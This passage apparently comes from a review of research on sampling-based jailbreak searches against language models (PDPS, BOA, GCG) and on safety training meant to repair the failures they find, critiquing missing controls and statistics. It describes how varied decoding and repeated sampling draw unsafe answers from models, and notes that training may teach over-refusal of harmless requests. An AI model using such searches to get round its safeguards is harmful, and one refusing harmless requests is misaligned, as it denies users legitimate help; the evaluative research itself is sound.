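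The paper doesn't name the model or the test set. The starting rate of 75% matches two of the sixteen pairs of model and test set in the main comparison, Qwen2.5 7B with AdvBench and Llama 2 13B with MaliciousInstruct. The first is more likely, because Hajra and colleagues used it for most of their smaller experiments. The 12-point lead over sampling is less certain than the lead over diverse beam search. If the test had 100 prompts, as elsewhere, the lead over sampling is a little less than two standard errors. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run.

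More importantly, Hajra and colleagues don't report whether the test prompts were separate from the prompts that supplied the training examples. If they were the same, the model may have learned to refuse those particular requests without becoming safer on new ones. PDPS would then have a further advantage, because it finds unsafe answers to more of the prompts, so the training would cover more of them. On Qwen2.5 7B with AdvBench, PDPS succeeded on 97% of prompts and sampling on 75%. But if the safety training used this model and dataset, coverage can't be the whole explanation, because diverse beam search succeeded on 88% and produced the worst repair. That fits the researchers' view that variety is what matters.

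They also do not report how the trained models handled harmless requests. Training that rewards refusals and punishes compliance can teach a model to refuse too much, and a model that refused everything would have scored 0% here. They could easily have checked for this by running the harmless requests from JailbreakBench before and after training.

The test may also make the repair look more complete than it is, because the further training, like ordinary safety training, may only have made unsafe answers rarer. If it divides ρ by ten on every prompt, 64 draws will find about as many failures as six or seven did before, but 640 draws will find about as many as 64 did. Running PDPS again on the repaired model, or drawing 1,024 answers, would help to show how much danger remains.

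### Models with stronger defences

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on a model hardened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal numbers to provoke harmful behaviour and teaches it to stay safe anyway. BOA found no unsafe answers under the default settings. With top-k at 5, it found them for 3 of 128 prompts (2.34%), compared with over 90% on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B at the same setting, so safety can evidently survive a change of decoding settings.

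Lin and colleagues don't name the model that received the training or give the search's success rate against it beforehand, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also don't report how many searches ran out of time. If most did, the 0% success rate shows only that ten minutes wasn't enough. As with the PDPS repair, a model that also refused harmless requests would score just as well.

A model's resistance to a search over answers to plain requests may also be a poor guide to how it handles altered ones. In experiments by Beyer and colleagues, the Llama 2 model with extra training and the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers both failed on 9% of plain requests after 1,000 answers. Altering the requests with GCG raised the failure rate to 52% for the Llama 2 model but only to 11% for the Llama 3 model. Beyer and colleagues suspect that the extra training had taught the Llama 2 model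 to recover from only one kind of compliant opening.
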